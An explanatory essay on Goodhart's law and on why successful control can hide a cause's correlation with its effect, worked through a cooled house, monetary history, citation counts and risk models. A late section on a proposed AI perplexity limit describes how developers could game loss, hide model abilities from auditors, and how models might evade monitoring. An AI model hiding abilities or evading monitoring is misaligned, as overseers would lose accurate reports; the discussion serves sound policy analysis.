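# Goodhart's law and what correlation shows about cause when a variable is controlled

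## Goodhart's law, correlation and control

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1969 to 1985. Most people know the law in a later, looser wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and apply it to measures as varied as exam results and citation counts.

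A lesser-known result describes the opposite problem: when someone already controls a quantity well, its causes can show no correlation with it. A furnace or an interest-rate policy that works can therefore appear in the data to have no effect. Anyone inferring causes from data on a controlled system, whether an economy or a human body, has to account for both this result and Goodhart's law.

Control here means acting on a system to keep a quantity near a chosen value. Statisticians also talk of "controlling for" a variable, which means comparing cases that share the same value of it. That is a separate operation, and "adjusting for" is a less confusing name for it.

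### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's slogan

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* reports his recollection that he was the Bank of England's only monetary economist. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", a wording now easiest to find in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

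Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces a first-person account in which Goodhart called his law a "humorous, throwaway line". He wrote that it rested on a limited set of observations about money-supply targets and lacked the deeper analysis behind the economist Robert Lucas's related critique of policy forecasting. He had never expected people to use it seriously.

The slogan about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the spread of audit through British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar line a year earlier in a chapter on the history of accountability. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less well the grade distinguishes between them.

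Goodhart's wording describes the collapse of a relation between a quantity that policymakers can steer and another that they care about, while Strathern's describes a single measure going bad. Dan Davies objected to this change in Back of Mind's *goodhart as epistemologist*. He pointed out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a perfectly good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The count of smallpox infections is likewise a very good measure of progress for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. On Davies's reading, Goodhart was warning about proxies, which are measured quantities that stand in for the goal. The goal is what the decision-maker actually wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Davies advises targeting the goal itself where possible, though he grants that this is no guarantee against people gaming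 the system.

Other readers have broadened the law further. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, written for researchers interested in open scholarship, defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. This definition doesn't mention a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the name for several distinct failures that occur when people push on a metric until pushing further does no good or does harm. Machine-learning researchers mostly inherited this usage, which keeps the part of Goodhart's sentence about pressure.

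### Correlation, causes and interventions

Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The usual coefficient ranges from 1, when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, to −1, when they lie exactly on a falling one, and is 0 when there is no straight-line relation. A quantity that never changes cannot correlate with anything, which matters a good deal when a variable is controlled.

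A and B may be correlated because A causes B, because B causes A, or because they have a common cause. The physicist who signs as jsd (2003) compares two American places where unusual diseases cluster, which a disease map alone does not distinguish. In Picher, Oklahoma, the place itself was making people ill, so moving everybody out would have helped them. Around the Mayo Clinic, people are ill before they come, so moving them out would be a terrible idea.

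The classic dispute over a common cause is about tobacco. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* recounts that Ronald Fisher, a smoker and one of the founders of modern statistics, held that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer could not prove that smoking caused the cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene that disposed people both to smoke and to develop cancer would produce the same figures. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but Fisher was right that the correlation alone could not settle the matter.

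Researchers distinguish these possibilities with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. A missing arrow means that there is no direct influence. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, but none between needle and storm. The needle still predicts storms well, because pressure affects both. Suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle down by hand. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the others in place. With the arrow from pressure to needle gone, nothing connects the needle to the weather, so pushing it down does not bring a storm.

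Most people know that correlation does not imply causation, but far fewer doubt that causation implies correlation. Fertiliser makes plants bigger, and fertiliser use correlates with plant size, as causes and their effects usually do. Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data rely on a formal version of this expectation, called faithfulness, which holds that variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it, so influences never exactly cancel. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarises this as "no causation without correlation". The usual defence is that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. That is reasonable for barley in a field, but control systems are designed to produce such cancellations.

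### The parts of a control loop

Kennaway describes a control system as something that keeps a measurable property of its surroundings at or close to a set value, despite other influences that would change it. A control system draws on a source of energy to act, so Kennaway excludes a nail that keeps a plank from moving, since it only resists passively. Examples of control systems include room thermostats, cruise control and the bodily processes that keep a mammal's core temperature nearly constant.

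Every such system has the same parts. The controlled variable is the quantity that the controller holds steady, such as a car's speed. The reference value is the level at which it is held, say 35 miles per hour. Disturbances are all the outside influences on the controlled variable, such as hills, headwinds and rough road. The control action is whatever the controller does to offset them, here pressing the accelerator more or less. These parts are the same whether the controller is a person or a circuit, but the reference value is easier to observe in some systems than in others. A cruise control shows it on a dial, while a living organism's reference value is inside the organism and may, Kennaway notes, be difficult to discover.

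Controllers also differ in what they respond to. A driver who eases off when the speedometer passes 35 is responding to the controlled variable itself. Engineers call this a closed loop, where the control action depends on the measured value of the controlled variable, which in turn depends on the control action. A driver who sees a hill ahead and presses the pedal before reaching it is responding to the disturbance directly. Most drivers respond in both ways.

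### A cooled house

An exercise that the statistician Cosma Shalizi set his students shows most of what control does to data. In *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (Shalizi, 2021), a house owner measures the temperature every morning and adjusts the heating or cooling to suit. Suppose the house is somewhere hot, so it only ever needs cooling. The outdoor temperature is the disturbance, D, the indoor temperature is the controlled variable, Y, and the amount of cooling, in degrees taken off the indoor temperature, is the control action, C. The owner wants the house at a reference value, y*, of 22 °C.

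Suppose that without cooling the house would be as hot as the street. When it is 28 °C outside, the resident sets the cooling to lower the indoor temperature by 6 degrees. When it is 36 °C outside, the resident sets it to lower the temperature by 14. It is 22 °C indoors on both days. The causal graph has an arrow from outdoor temperature to indoor temperature, because heat comes through the walls, and one from cooling to indoor temperature. It also has an arrow from outdoor temperature to cooling, but only because the resident checks the weather.

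No resident does this perfectly. Shalizi allows for sloppiness both in reading the thermometer and in setting the machine. The control error, u, is the part of the control action that comes from these slips rather than from responding to the disturbance. The indoor temperature also fluctuates slightly for other reasons, such as an open door or a hot oven.

As described, this is an open loop, because the resident looks at the outdoor thermometer. A thermostat on the living-room wall would close the loop. The third arrow would then start at the indoor temperature instead of the outdoor temperature, and influence would run in a circle. The daily records from the two houses might look much the same.

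### Two ways to misread a correlation

Before the resident had any cooling, the house was as hot as the street, so a thermometer in the hall also showed the temperature outside accurately. Suppose someone who wants a cooler street sees in the records that the two temperatures agree closely, and installs cooling in the hall. The hall thermometer falls to 22 °C and stays there. The street is as hot as before, and the hall thermometer no longer indicates the temperature outside.

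Goodhart warned against this error of relying on a correlation for control when it will fail once used that way. The plan looks absurd because everyone knows which way heat flows between a street and a hall. In the early 1970s nobody had comparable knowledge about money and national income, and central banks chose their targets by looking for the most stable relationship in past data. Gaming is probably the most common reason a regularity collapses where a target affects people's pay, but a regularity can also collapse without it, and nobody in the house has cheated. The hall thermometer is still a good measure of the temperature in the hall, so Strathern's slogan, taken literally, is false here, although Goodhart's sentence is true.

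The other error comes after the cooling is working. A visitor who knows nothing about air conditioning looks through a summer's records. The amount of cooling varies widely from day to day, but the indoor temperature hardly changes, and the two show almost no correlation. The visitor concludes that the machine is useless and advises the resident to save the electricity. The mistake is to infer from the lack of correlation that cooling has no effect on temperature, when the correlation is missing because the air conditioner keeps the temperature steady.

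*Control and Correlation* (2022), by the pseudonymous bloggers at Slime Mold Time Mold, quotes a causal inference textbook's example of the same mistake. A sailor on a lake moves her rudder back and forth to offset the wind exactly, so the boat goes straight, and an onlooker concludes that the rudder is broken. The bloggers add the example of a driver called Frank, who holds his car at 35 miles per hour over hilly country. Frank's records are misleading because the slope of the road correlates strongly with his use of the accelerator and the brake, while the speed correlates with nothing. An analyst who did not know about cars might well discard the speed as irrelevant, even though Frank uses both pedals to control it.

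Economists call this Milton Friedman's thermostat, although Friedman did not quite make the argument. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. The economist Nick Rowe drew the statistical conclusion in a 2012 blog post. If the driver is doing the job right, Rowe wrote, speed should have zero correlation with both the pedal and the hills, and any remaining fluctuations in speed should be unrelated to anything the driver can see (reproduced by Durusau). The British monetarist Alan Walters had already observed in 1966 that under a perfectly successful monetary authority the growth of money would vary and the growth of income would not (quoted in Utopia, You Are Standing In It,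 *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*).

The two errors are easy to confuse in practice because both involve a correlation that is absent under control. Suppose a policymaker finds a correlation between an instrument and a goal, starts to use the instrument, and sees the correlation vanish. The instrument may never have affected the goal, or it may affect the goal so well that the policymaker has been able to cancel every disturbance. The policymaker can tell which by checking whether the goal still varies as it did before. In the house that was meant to cool the street, the street temperature keeps varying as before, while in the house with a competent resident, the temperature that the resident cares about is now steady.

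A correlation depends on the regime that produced the data, meaning the rules, habits and devices in force at the time. The errors all come from treating it as a fixed property of the things it relates. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers this dependence central to the law. Steele argues that the regularities are genuine rather than spurious, but depend heavily on the institutions operating when the figures were collected. Likewise, in the house, changing who sets the cooling is enough to change every correlation in the record.

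| Who sets the cooling | Indoor and outdoor temperature | Cooling and outdoor temperature | Cooling and indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no cooling) | Rise and fall together | None, as cooling never varies | None, as cooling never varies |
| The resident, aiming at 22 °C | No correlation | Rise and fall together | Almost no correlation |
| A coin tossed each morning, for light or heavy cooling | Rise and fall together | No correlation | More cooling, cooler house |

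The coin toss is an intervention that removes the causal arrow from outdoor temperature to cooling, so the machine's cooling effect on the house becomes clear in the record. The house is also uncomfortable that summer, because nobody is holding it at 22 °C any more. The walls still let in heat and the machine removes it, as they did before the intervention.

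## Why a correlation can fail once policy relies on it

Goodhart's remark came out of the Bank of England's attempts to predict how much money people would hold. If people reliably hold a certain amount at given levels of income, prices and interest rates, a central bank can steer the money stock by changing interest rates, and can treat fast money growth as a sign that spending is growing fast. In 1972 L. D. D. Price concluded in the Bank's *Bulletin* that equations predicting money holdings from these variables were accurate enough to guide monetary policy. Two years later the Bank published evidence that some of the equations no longer predicted accurately.

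### The British demand for money after 1971

Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England paper of 1974, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to forecast the next ten quarters. Narrow money, M1, was roughly cash and current accounts. Broad money, M3, also included deposits that paid interest. With every quantity in logarithms, the equations had this general form:

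*money people want to hold = constant + a × real income + price level − b × interest rate on other assets*

Actual holdings moved part of the way towards the desired amount each quarter. In the M3 equation, they closed about 36% of the gap per quarter, or a little over 80% in a year.

If the equations had stayed valid, only about one forecast in twenty would have missed by more than two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a miss in the fitted period). Eight of the ten M3 forecasts missed by that much, all of them too low, and a ninth was too low by a smaller margin. This happened even though Hacche started each forecast from the previous quarter's actual money stock, so errors could not build up. The M1 equation had only two misses of more than two standard errors. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

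Hacche's explanation was a banking reform called Competition and Credit Control, which took effect in September 1971. Until then the big clearing banks had agreed among themselves to pay depositors 2 percentage points less than the Bank's own rate, and the authorities had capped bank lending. After the reform ended both restraints, the clearing banks began to bid for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for interest-bearing deposits. Private holdings of these certificates rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in five quarters. At times a large company could borrow on its overdraft and redeposit the money at a higher rate, which increased M3 without anyone spending the money.

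The pattern of errors fits this account. M1 contained none of the deposits that banks were now competing for, and it stayed fairly predictable. The forecasts for companies' holdings of broad money were the worst, missing by over 11% in one quarter. Canada had abolished a similar bankers' cartel in 1967, and its money figures behaved in much the same way over the next two years. The economists Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis thought instead that the authorities had supplied more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche replied that such an excess should have shown up in M1 as well.

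He also re-estimated the M3 equation with the interest rate on certificates of deposit included from late 1971. The forecasts improved considerably, but the estimated long-run effect of income on money roughly doubled, so the new interest rate can't fully explain the breakdown. In the original equation, the income effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Price's estimates of the same effect had been several times as large. Part of the apparent collapse may therefore reflect a relation that was always weaker than it seemed.

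The episode is weaker evidence for the slogan about targets than its fame suggests. Britain published no target for money growth until 1976. The authorities were already giving the money figures more weight as indicators, but Hacche noted that they did not directly control the money stock and could only influence it through interest rates. He attributed the failure of the M3 equation to a change in the rules for banks, and concluded only that it is unwise to count on stable money-demand relations when bank regulation changes.

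In *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, Goodhart (2007) said that others credited him "without much justification" with undermining monetarism, the doctrine that governments should hold down inflation by restraining the money supply. He had opposed Milton Friedman's rule of a fixed rate of money growth, but he was shocked at how easily British governments went from treating broad money as the centrepiece of economic policy to ignoring it. He argued that economists now gave the money figures too little weight. One of his main reasons was that banks' willingness to lend changes over time, which affects both the money supply and what people can spend.

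### When the proxy and the goal share a cause

Goodhart's point about lending can be drawn as a small causal graph:

*money stock ← banks' willingness to lend → spending*

When banks lend more freely, each loan creates a deposit, which adds to the money stock, and the borrower usually spends the proceeds. Money growth therefore predicts spending. But the money stock can also rise for other reasons, as it did when British companies borrowed in order to redeposit. If money itself does not affect spending, such a rise leaves spending unchanged. Monetarists held that money does affect spending, and this was much of what they and their opponents disagreed about.

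The size of the mistake is easy to work out. Let X be the shared cause, P the proxy and G the goal, with

*P = X + e* and *G = X + f*,

where e and f are unrelated errors. If X has a variance of 4 and each error a variance of 1, P and G have a correlation of 0.8, and the best straight-line prediction is that G rises by 0.8 for every unit of P. A policymaker who pushes P up by 10 units therefore expects G to rise by 8. It rises by nothing. The figure of 0.8 was a correct description of data in which X was moving both variables, and it has no bearing on what happens when somebody moves P alone.

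A relation is structural for an intervention if it still holds after that intervention. The equation G = X + f is structural for an intervention on P because setting P does not change it, but the prediction G = 0.8P is not. A relation can hold under one intervention and fail under another.

### When people respond to the new rule

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations economists used to forecast the effects of policy were not structural in this sense. The equations summarised how households and firms had behaved, and that behaviour depended on what people expected the government to do. A change in policy would change those expectations, which would change the behaviour and therefore the equations. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

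One of Lucas's own examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 6% whenever inflation turns out as people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

*unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)*

For years inflation varies around 2%, and people expect 2%. The records lie along the line *unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation*. A government that assumes it can choose any point on this line will conclude that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 4%. It adopts a policy of 6% inflation, people come to expect that rate, and unemployment returns to 6%. The records now lie along a different line, *unemployment = 9 − 0.5 × inflation*.

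The causal graph has two routes from policy to unemployment:

*policy rule → actual inflation → unemployment*

*policy rule → expected inflation → unemployment*

Under the old policy, expected inflation never changed, so its effect could not appear in the data. Interest on large deposits at British banks is a similar case. Before 1971, the banks' cartel tied the main deposit rate to the Bank of England's rate, and Hacche could find no effect of deposit rates on broad money in that period. Afterwards, the rate on certificates of deposit seemed to matter a good deal.

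Nobody in Lucas's example is cheating, and the equation that includes expectations still holds. A government that surprised people once would get lower unemployment for a while, and the effect might last for years if people were slow to revise their expectations. The critique gives a reason to expect a fitted relation to shift when policy changes, but estimating how far and how fast it will shift requires evidence about the people concerned.

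The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with people who have a stake in the indicator itself. He wrote in the 1970s that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more it attracts attempts to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", as Manheim and Garrabrant quote him. This is Campbell's law. It makes two separate claims, one about the number and one about the work. School tests were among his examples. In ordinary teaching they can be a fair guide to what pupils know, but once the scores become the purpose of teaching, they are a poorer guide and the teaching gets worse too. The graph is

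*knowledge → test score ← coaching ← rewards for high scores*

Before scores were rewarded, schools did little coaching, and nearly all the variation in scores came from knowledge. Afterwards, a high score may come from knowledge or coaching. If coaching also takes time away from other lessons, it affects knowledge too, and pupils may end up with better scores but less knowledge.

### When the system leaves its familiar range

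A relation can also fail where the proxy really does cause the goal and nobody reacts to anything. Take the simplest possible graph:

*fertiliser → yield*

Suppose the gain in yield from F units of fertiliser is 10F − 0.5F². Farmers who have only used between 0 and 2 units see gains of 0, 9.5 and 18 at 0, 1 and 2 units, which are close to a straight line of 9 per unit. At 10 units that line predicts a gain of 90, but the real gain is 50. At 20 units it predicts 180, but the real gain is zero. Fertiliser does affect yield, and the old data were accurate, but they covered too narrow a range to show the curve.

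This failure is awkward for policy because policies often aim to move a quantity to a level it has not reached before. A trial at 10 units would reveal the problem. More data from farms using 2 units or less would help very little unless the measurements were precise enough to show the slight bend.

### Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds. The regressional kind occurs because selecting high scores on a noisy proxy also selects favourable noise. The extremal kind occurs outside the familiar range. They divide it into cases like the fertiliser line, where the fitted model was too simple, and cases where the process itself changes beyond some boundary. For example, a gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was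 designed for, so a given reading goes with more damage than it did in weaker winds.

Both of these can happen when someone merely selects among existing cases. In the causal kind, a regulator acts on the system, and the action changes how the proxy relates to the goal. The paper describes three versions, which differ in what the regulator sets:

| What the regulator sets | Graph | Relation between proxy and goal afterwards | Effect on the goal |
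|---|---|---|---|
| A shared cause, X | proxy ← X → goal | Only unrelated errors still vary, so the correlation disappears | May well improve |
| A step between them, X | goal → X → proxy | None | Often none |
| The proxy itself | Any graph in which the proxy affects nothing else | None | None |

Setting the shared cause is the least obvious of these cases, because the policy can succeed. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. The teacher trains general test-taking skill, which helps with both. Both scores may rise, but students now differ less in that skill, so one score predicts the other less well. In the equations above, fixing X at a high value raises both P and G but cuts their correlation from 0.8 to zero. The policymaker gets what they wanted, but can no longer use P to find further improvements.

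A policy can act on a step between the goal and the proxy. For example, a council that wants good roads might count complaints about potholes. Potholes lead to phone calls, which lead to recorded complaints. If the council closes the phone line, the count falls to zero but the potholes remain. More simply, someone can change the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters the marks. Acting on money when only lending matters is the same kind of error, although the person making it may be honest.

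Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal failure can occur without any mistake about the original relation. A planner may have an excellent model of wind speeds and use it to choose a site for windmills. Building enough windmills slows the wind, so the model that was accurate before they were built no longer describes the site.

The adversarial kind involves other people with their own goals. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In the formal version, the incentive adds the regulator's proxy to the other person's existing goals. That person then looks for a cause of the proxy that was constant or unnoticed in the original data, such as cobra farming or exam coaching, and increases it.

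Someone who can predict how a regulator will choose can influence the outcome without being offered a bounty. Suppose a regulator picks cases that score high on a proxy, which is the sum of the regulator's goal and an irrelevant feature. A lobbyist with a separate goal puts forward cases in which the product of the lobbyist's goal and the irrelevant feature is high. In these cases both are positive or both are negative, so if the feature averages zero, the product has no overall correlation with the lobbyist's goal. But the regulator then favours the cases where the feature is positive, and in those the lobbyist's goal tends to be positive too. Manheim and Garrabrant name this model after Campbell, though his own sentence covers much more.

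Real events do not fit neatly into these categories. In 1971, for example, the authorities changed the structure of the banking market, banks and companies pursued their own profit within it, and deposit rates moved outside their historical pattern. Lucas's critique does not fit cleanly into any category, because the people it describes respond to policy without trying to influence a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the categories often occur together and do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed. The taxonomy is most useful for deciding what to check before acting.

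### Why the thermostat is an exception to the slogan

The graph for Davies's thermostat explains why it escapes the slogan:

*heating → room temperature → thermometer reading*

A measure can safely serve as a target if the available actions can change it only by changing the thing people care about. Heating meets this condition when it can change the thermostat's reading only by changing the temperature of the room. Exam coaching breaks the condition because it raises scores without increasing knowledge. Holding a desk lamp next to the thermostat also breaks the condition, because the lamp raises the reading, the heating switches off, and the room gets colder.

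The correlation between a thermometer's reading and the temperature can fall even when the thermometer is sound. Suppose the thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. In an unheated room whose temperature varies with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the correlation is 0.9998. If a thermostat reduces that standard deviation to 0.1 °C, the correlation drops to about 0.71. The thermometer is as accurate as before, but the temperature varies less, so error accounts for more of the variation in the readings. A falling correlation between a measure and a goal is therefore a reason to check whether the measure has been corrupted, but it is not enough to prove that it has.

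### Citation counts and risk models

That caution applies to a well-known statistical study of the h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, but they don't have 21 with at least 21. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and universities soon used it in hiring and promotion. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner analysed millions of articles and hundreds of millions of citations across biology, computer science, economics and physics. They found that the correlation between scientists' h-index and their scientific awards had declined substantially.

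Koltun and Hafner tied the decline to changing patterns of authorship, and some of those changes have nothing to do with the h-index. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson lists 5,154 authors, largely because it took that many people to build and run the experiments, and each of them receives full credit for every citation. The decline is also what one would expect if scientists had learned to raise their h-index without doing work that their colleagues admire. They can cite themselves, split one result into several papers, or trade places on each other's author lists.

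Koltun and Hafner also tested a version of the index that divides each paper's citations equally among its authors. If a paper has 500 citations and 1,000 authors, each author is credited with half a citation instead of 500. The adjusted index's correlation with awards weakened less, which supports the authorship explanation. This result does not show why author lists grew. If researchers added names because committees reward a high h-index, the growth is an instance of Campbell's law. Awards may have changed too, for instance if committees were slow to recognise work by large teams. Comparing fields or countries that adopted the index at different times would help to separate these explanations.

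In finance, the argument rests more on mechanism than on a single statistic. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the economist Jón Daníelsson (2002) proposed as a corollary to Goodhart's law that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. Banks commonly use past prices to estimate "value at risk", a loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. Those prices came from a market in which some traders sold when prices fell and others bought.

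Suppose regulators now require every bank to keep its value at risk below a limit. When prices become more volatile, measured risk rises at all the banks together, and they all have to sell. The selling pushes prices down further and makes them more volatile still. The regulation has added an arrow from measured risk to sales, and so closed a loop:

*measured risk → forced sales → price swings → measured risk*

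The model may work well on ordinary days and fail in a crisis, when banks need it most. The argument is strong, but it is hard to tell how much of any particular crash it explains. Investors sold together in panics long before anyone regulated value at risk, and a bank close to its limit might have wanted to sell anyway. The corollary is most persuasive where many firms use similar models and few large buyers are exempt from the rule.

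### A proposed limit on AI perplexity

Language models with lower perplexity, which means they predict text better, have generally been more capable. In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI proposed a new use for this well-established correlation. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. Perplexity is calculated from the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next in a text. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

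Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, endorsed perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

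Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at the rival developer Anthropic, replied in December. Loss is an excellent research tool, wrote Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and being helpful. The graph has a second arrow into capability that the proxy misses:

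*loss ← quality of pretraining → capability ← reinforcement learning*

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

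Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, explains that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately crude example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Subtler versions might use a different training objective or a different way of dividing text into fragments, and it could be unclear to an auditor whether these counted as cheating.

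Until now, developers have wanted a low loss because it usually meant a better model, so none of them had a reason to make the number look worse. The historical correlation between loss and capability comes entirely from that period. Under a limit, a company near the threshold would gain from a higher loss, and could raise it directly without changing the model's capability.

Kaplan is still concerned that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much progress they could make that way. It estimates that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this carried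 over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The reduction might be smaller because developers were also free to improve pretraining during the period studied.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They expect others would notice the worst gaming and could amend the standard, as long as competent auditors read the training code and data and tried to draw out abilities that a company had hidden. Kaplan also wants to measure capability after all training is complete, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would block some ways of gaming the proxy, but each new measure would need the same scrutiny.

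In early December 2026 the limit was only a proposal. The gap between loss and capability has been observed in OpenAI's models, but it arose without any limit in force. The mechanisms above predict that developers would game a limit or shift their efforts to escape it, but nobody has observed this yet.

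## How successful control hides a cause

The cooled house is simple enough for a few lines of algebra to show where the correlation goes. D is again the outdoor temperature, C the cooling, Y the indoor temperature and y* the resident's 22 °C. Let the records now cover a whole year, with heating on cold days counted as negative cooling. The simplest version of Shalizi's model has one equation for the house and one for the resident:

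Y = D − C + e

C = D − y* + u

The term e covers the small indoor fluctuations from other causes, and u is the control error. D, u and e are independent of one another. Putting the resident's equation into the equation for the house gives

Y = D − (D − y* + u) + e = y* − u + e

D no longer appears in the equation for Y. The weather heats the house all year, degree for degree, but the indoor temperature varies only with the two small errors. D and Y are therefore uncorrelated, and collecting more data will not change that.

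Suppose D has a standard deviation of 10 °C, and u and e each have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The correlation between two variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because D, u and e are independent, only the terms that two variables share contribute to their covariance.

| Pair | Covariance | Standard deviations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature (D) and cooling (C) | 100 | 10 and 10.05 | 0.995 |
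| Outdoor temperature (D) and indoor temperature (Y) | 0 | 10 and 1.41 | 0 |
| Cooling (C) and indoor temperature (Y) | −1 | 10.05 and 1.41 | −0.07 |

The correlation of −0.07 comes entirely from the resident's slips and would be exactly zero without them. When the resident sets the cooling a degree too high, the house is a degree too cool, but these slips are tiny compared with the changes in cooling that follow the weather. A straight line fitted to C and Y has a slope of about −0.01, so the machine looks a hundredth as powerful as it is. An analyst would need about 800 daily readings before a correlation of −0.07 was two standard errors from zero, the usual standard for distinguishing a correlation from chance.

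If e disappeared as well, the indoor temperature would never change and its correlation with anything would be undefined. *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* (2021), a blog post, makes this point about a car at constant speed. It adds that once the speed varies, its correlation with the position of the accelerator can be positive, negative or zero, even though pressing the accelerator always makes the car go faster. The post also mentions that a correlation can be lost through selection bias or because a relation changes direction. For example, watering a plant helps it grow up to a point, but too much water harms it.

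### A resident who slightly misjudges the cooling

D cancels exactly only if the resident uses one degree of cooling for each extra degree outside. Suppose the resident uses b degrees instead, and chooses the settings so that the house still averages 22 °C. Then Y contains an extra term, (1 − b) × D, which is the part of the weather the resident has not offset.

| Cooling per extra degree outside (b) | Standard deviation of Y | Correlation of D and Y | Correlation of C and Y |
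|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.73 °C | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.42 °C | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 °C | 0 | −0.07 |
| 1.1 | 1.73 °C | −0.58 | −0.63 |

A resident who uses 0.9 degrees of cooling for each degree of outdoor heat would hardly notice the difference in comfort. But cooling and indoor temperature now have a correlation of 0.51, and an analyst who read this as cause and effect would conclude that the air conditioner heats the house. The correlation is positive because the air conditioner runs hardest on the hottest days, when the house is still a little warm. A resident who uses 1.1 degrees cools too much, so the house is coolest when the street is hottest, and hot weather appears to cool the house. A degree of cooling lowers the indoor temperature by exactly one degree in every row, and only the resident's habits differ.

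Near-perfect cancellation hides a cause almost as well as perfect cancellation and is much easier to achieve. In *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, Shalizi gives 0.999 as an example of miscalibration and notes that everything then works as usual because the cancellation is inexact. This is true in principle, but with the standard deviations used here, the correlation between D and Y would be 0.007, and distinguishing that from zero would take about 80,000 daily readings, or some 220 years.

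In one of Shalizi's exercises, the resident can set the cooling only by yesterday's temperature. If temperatures on successive days have a correlation of 0.9, the resident can offset the predictable part of today's weather, but the rest, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 °C, still affects the indoor temperature. Indoor temperature then has a correlation of 0.41 with today's outdoor temperature, none with yesterday's, and only −0.02 with the cooling. The weather's effect is now visible because the resident could not fully predict the weather, but the cooling's effect is harder to see than before.

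### A controller that senses only the controlled variable

A thermostat on the living-room wall has no information about the weather. It might seem that such a controller could not offset the disturbance closely enough to hide its effect, but Kennaway showed by simulation that it can. His first example adds the control action to the disturbance instead of subtracting it:

Y = C + D

rate of change of C = k × (y* − Y)

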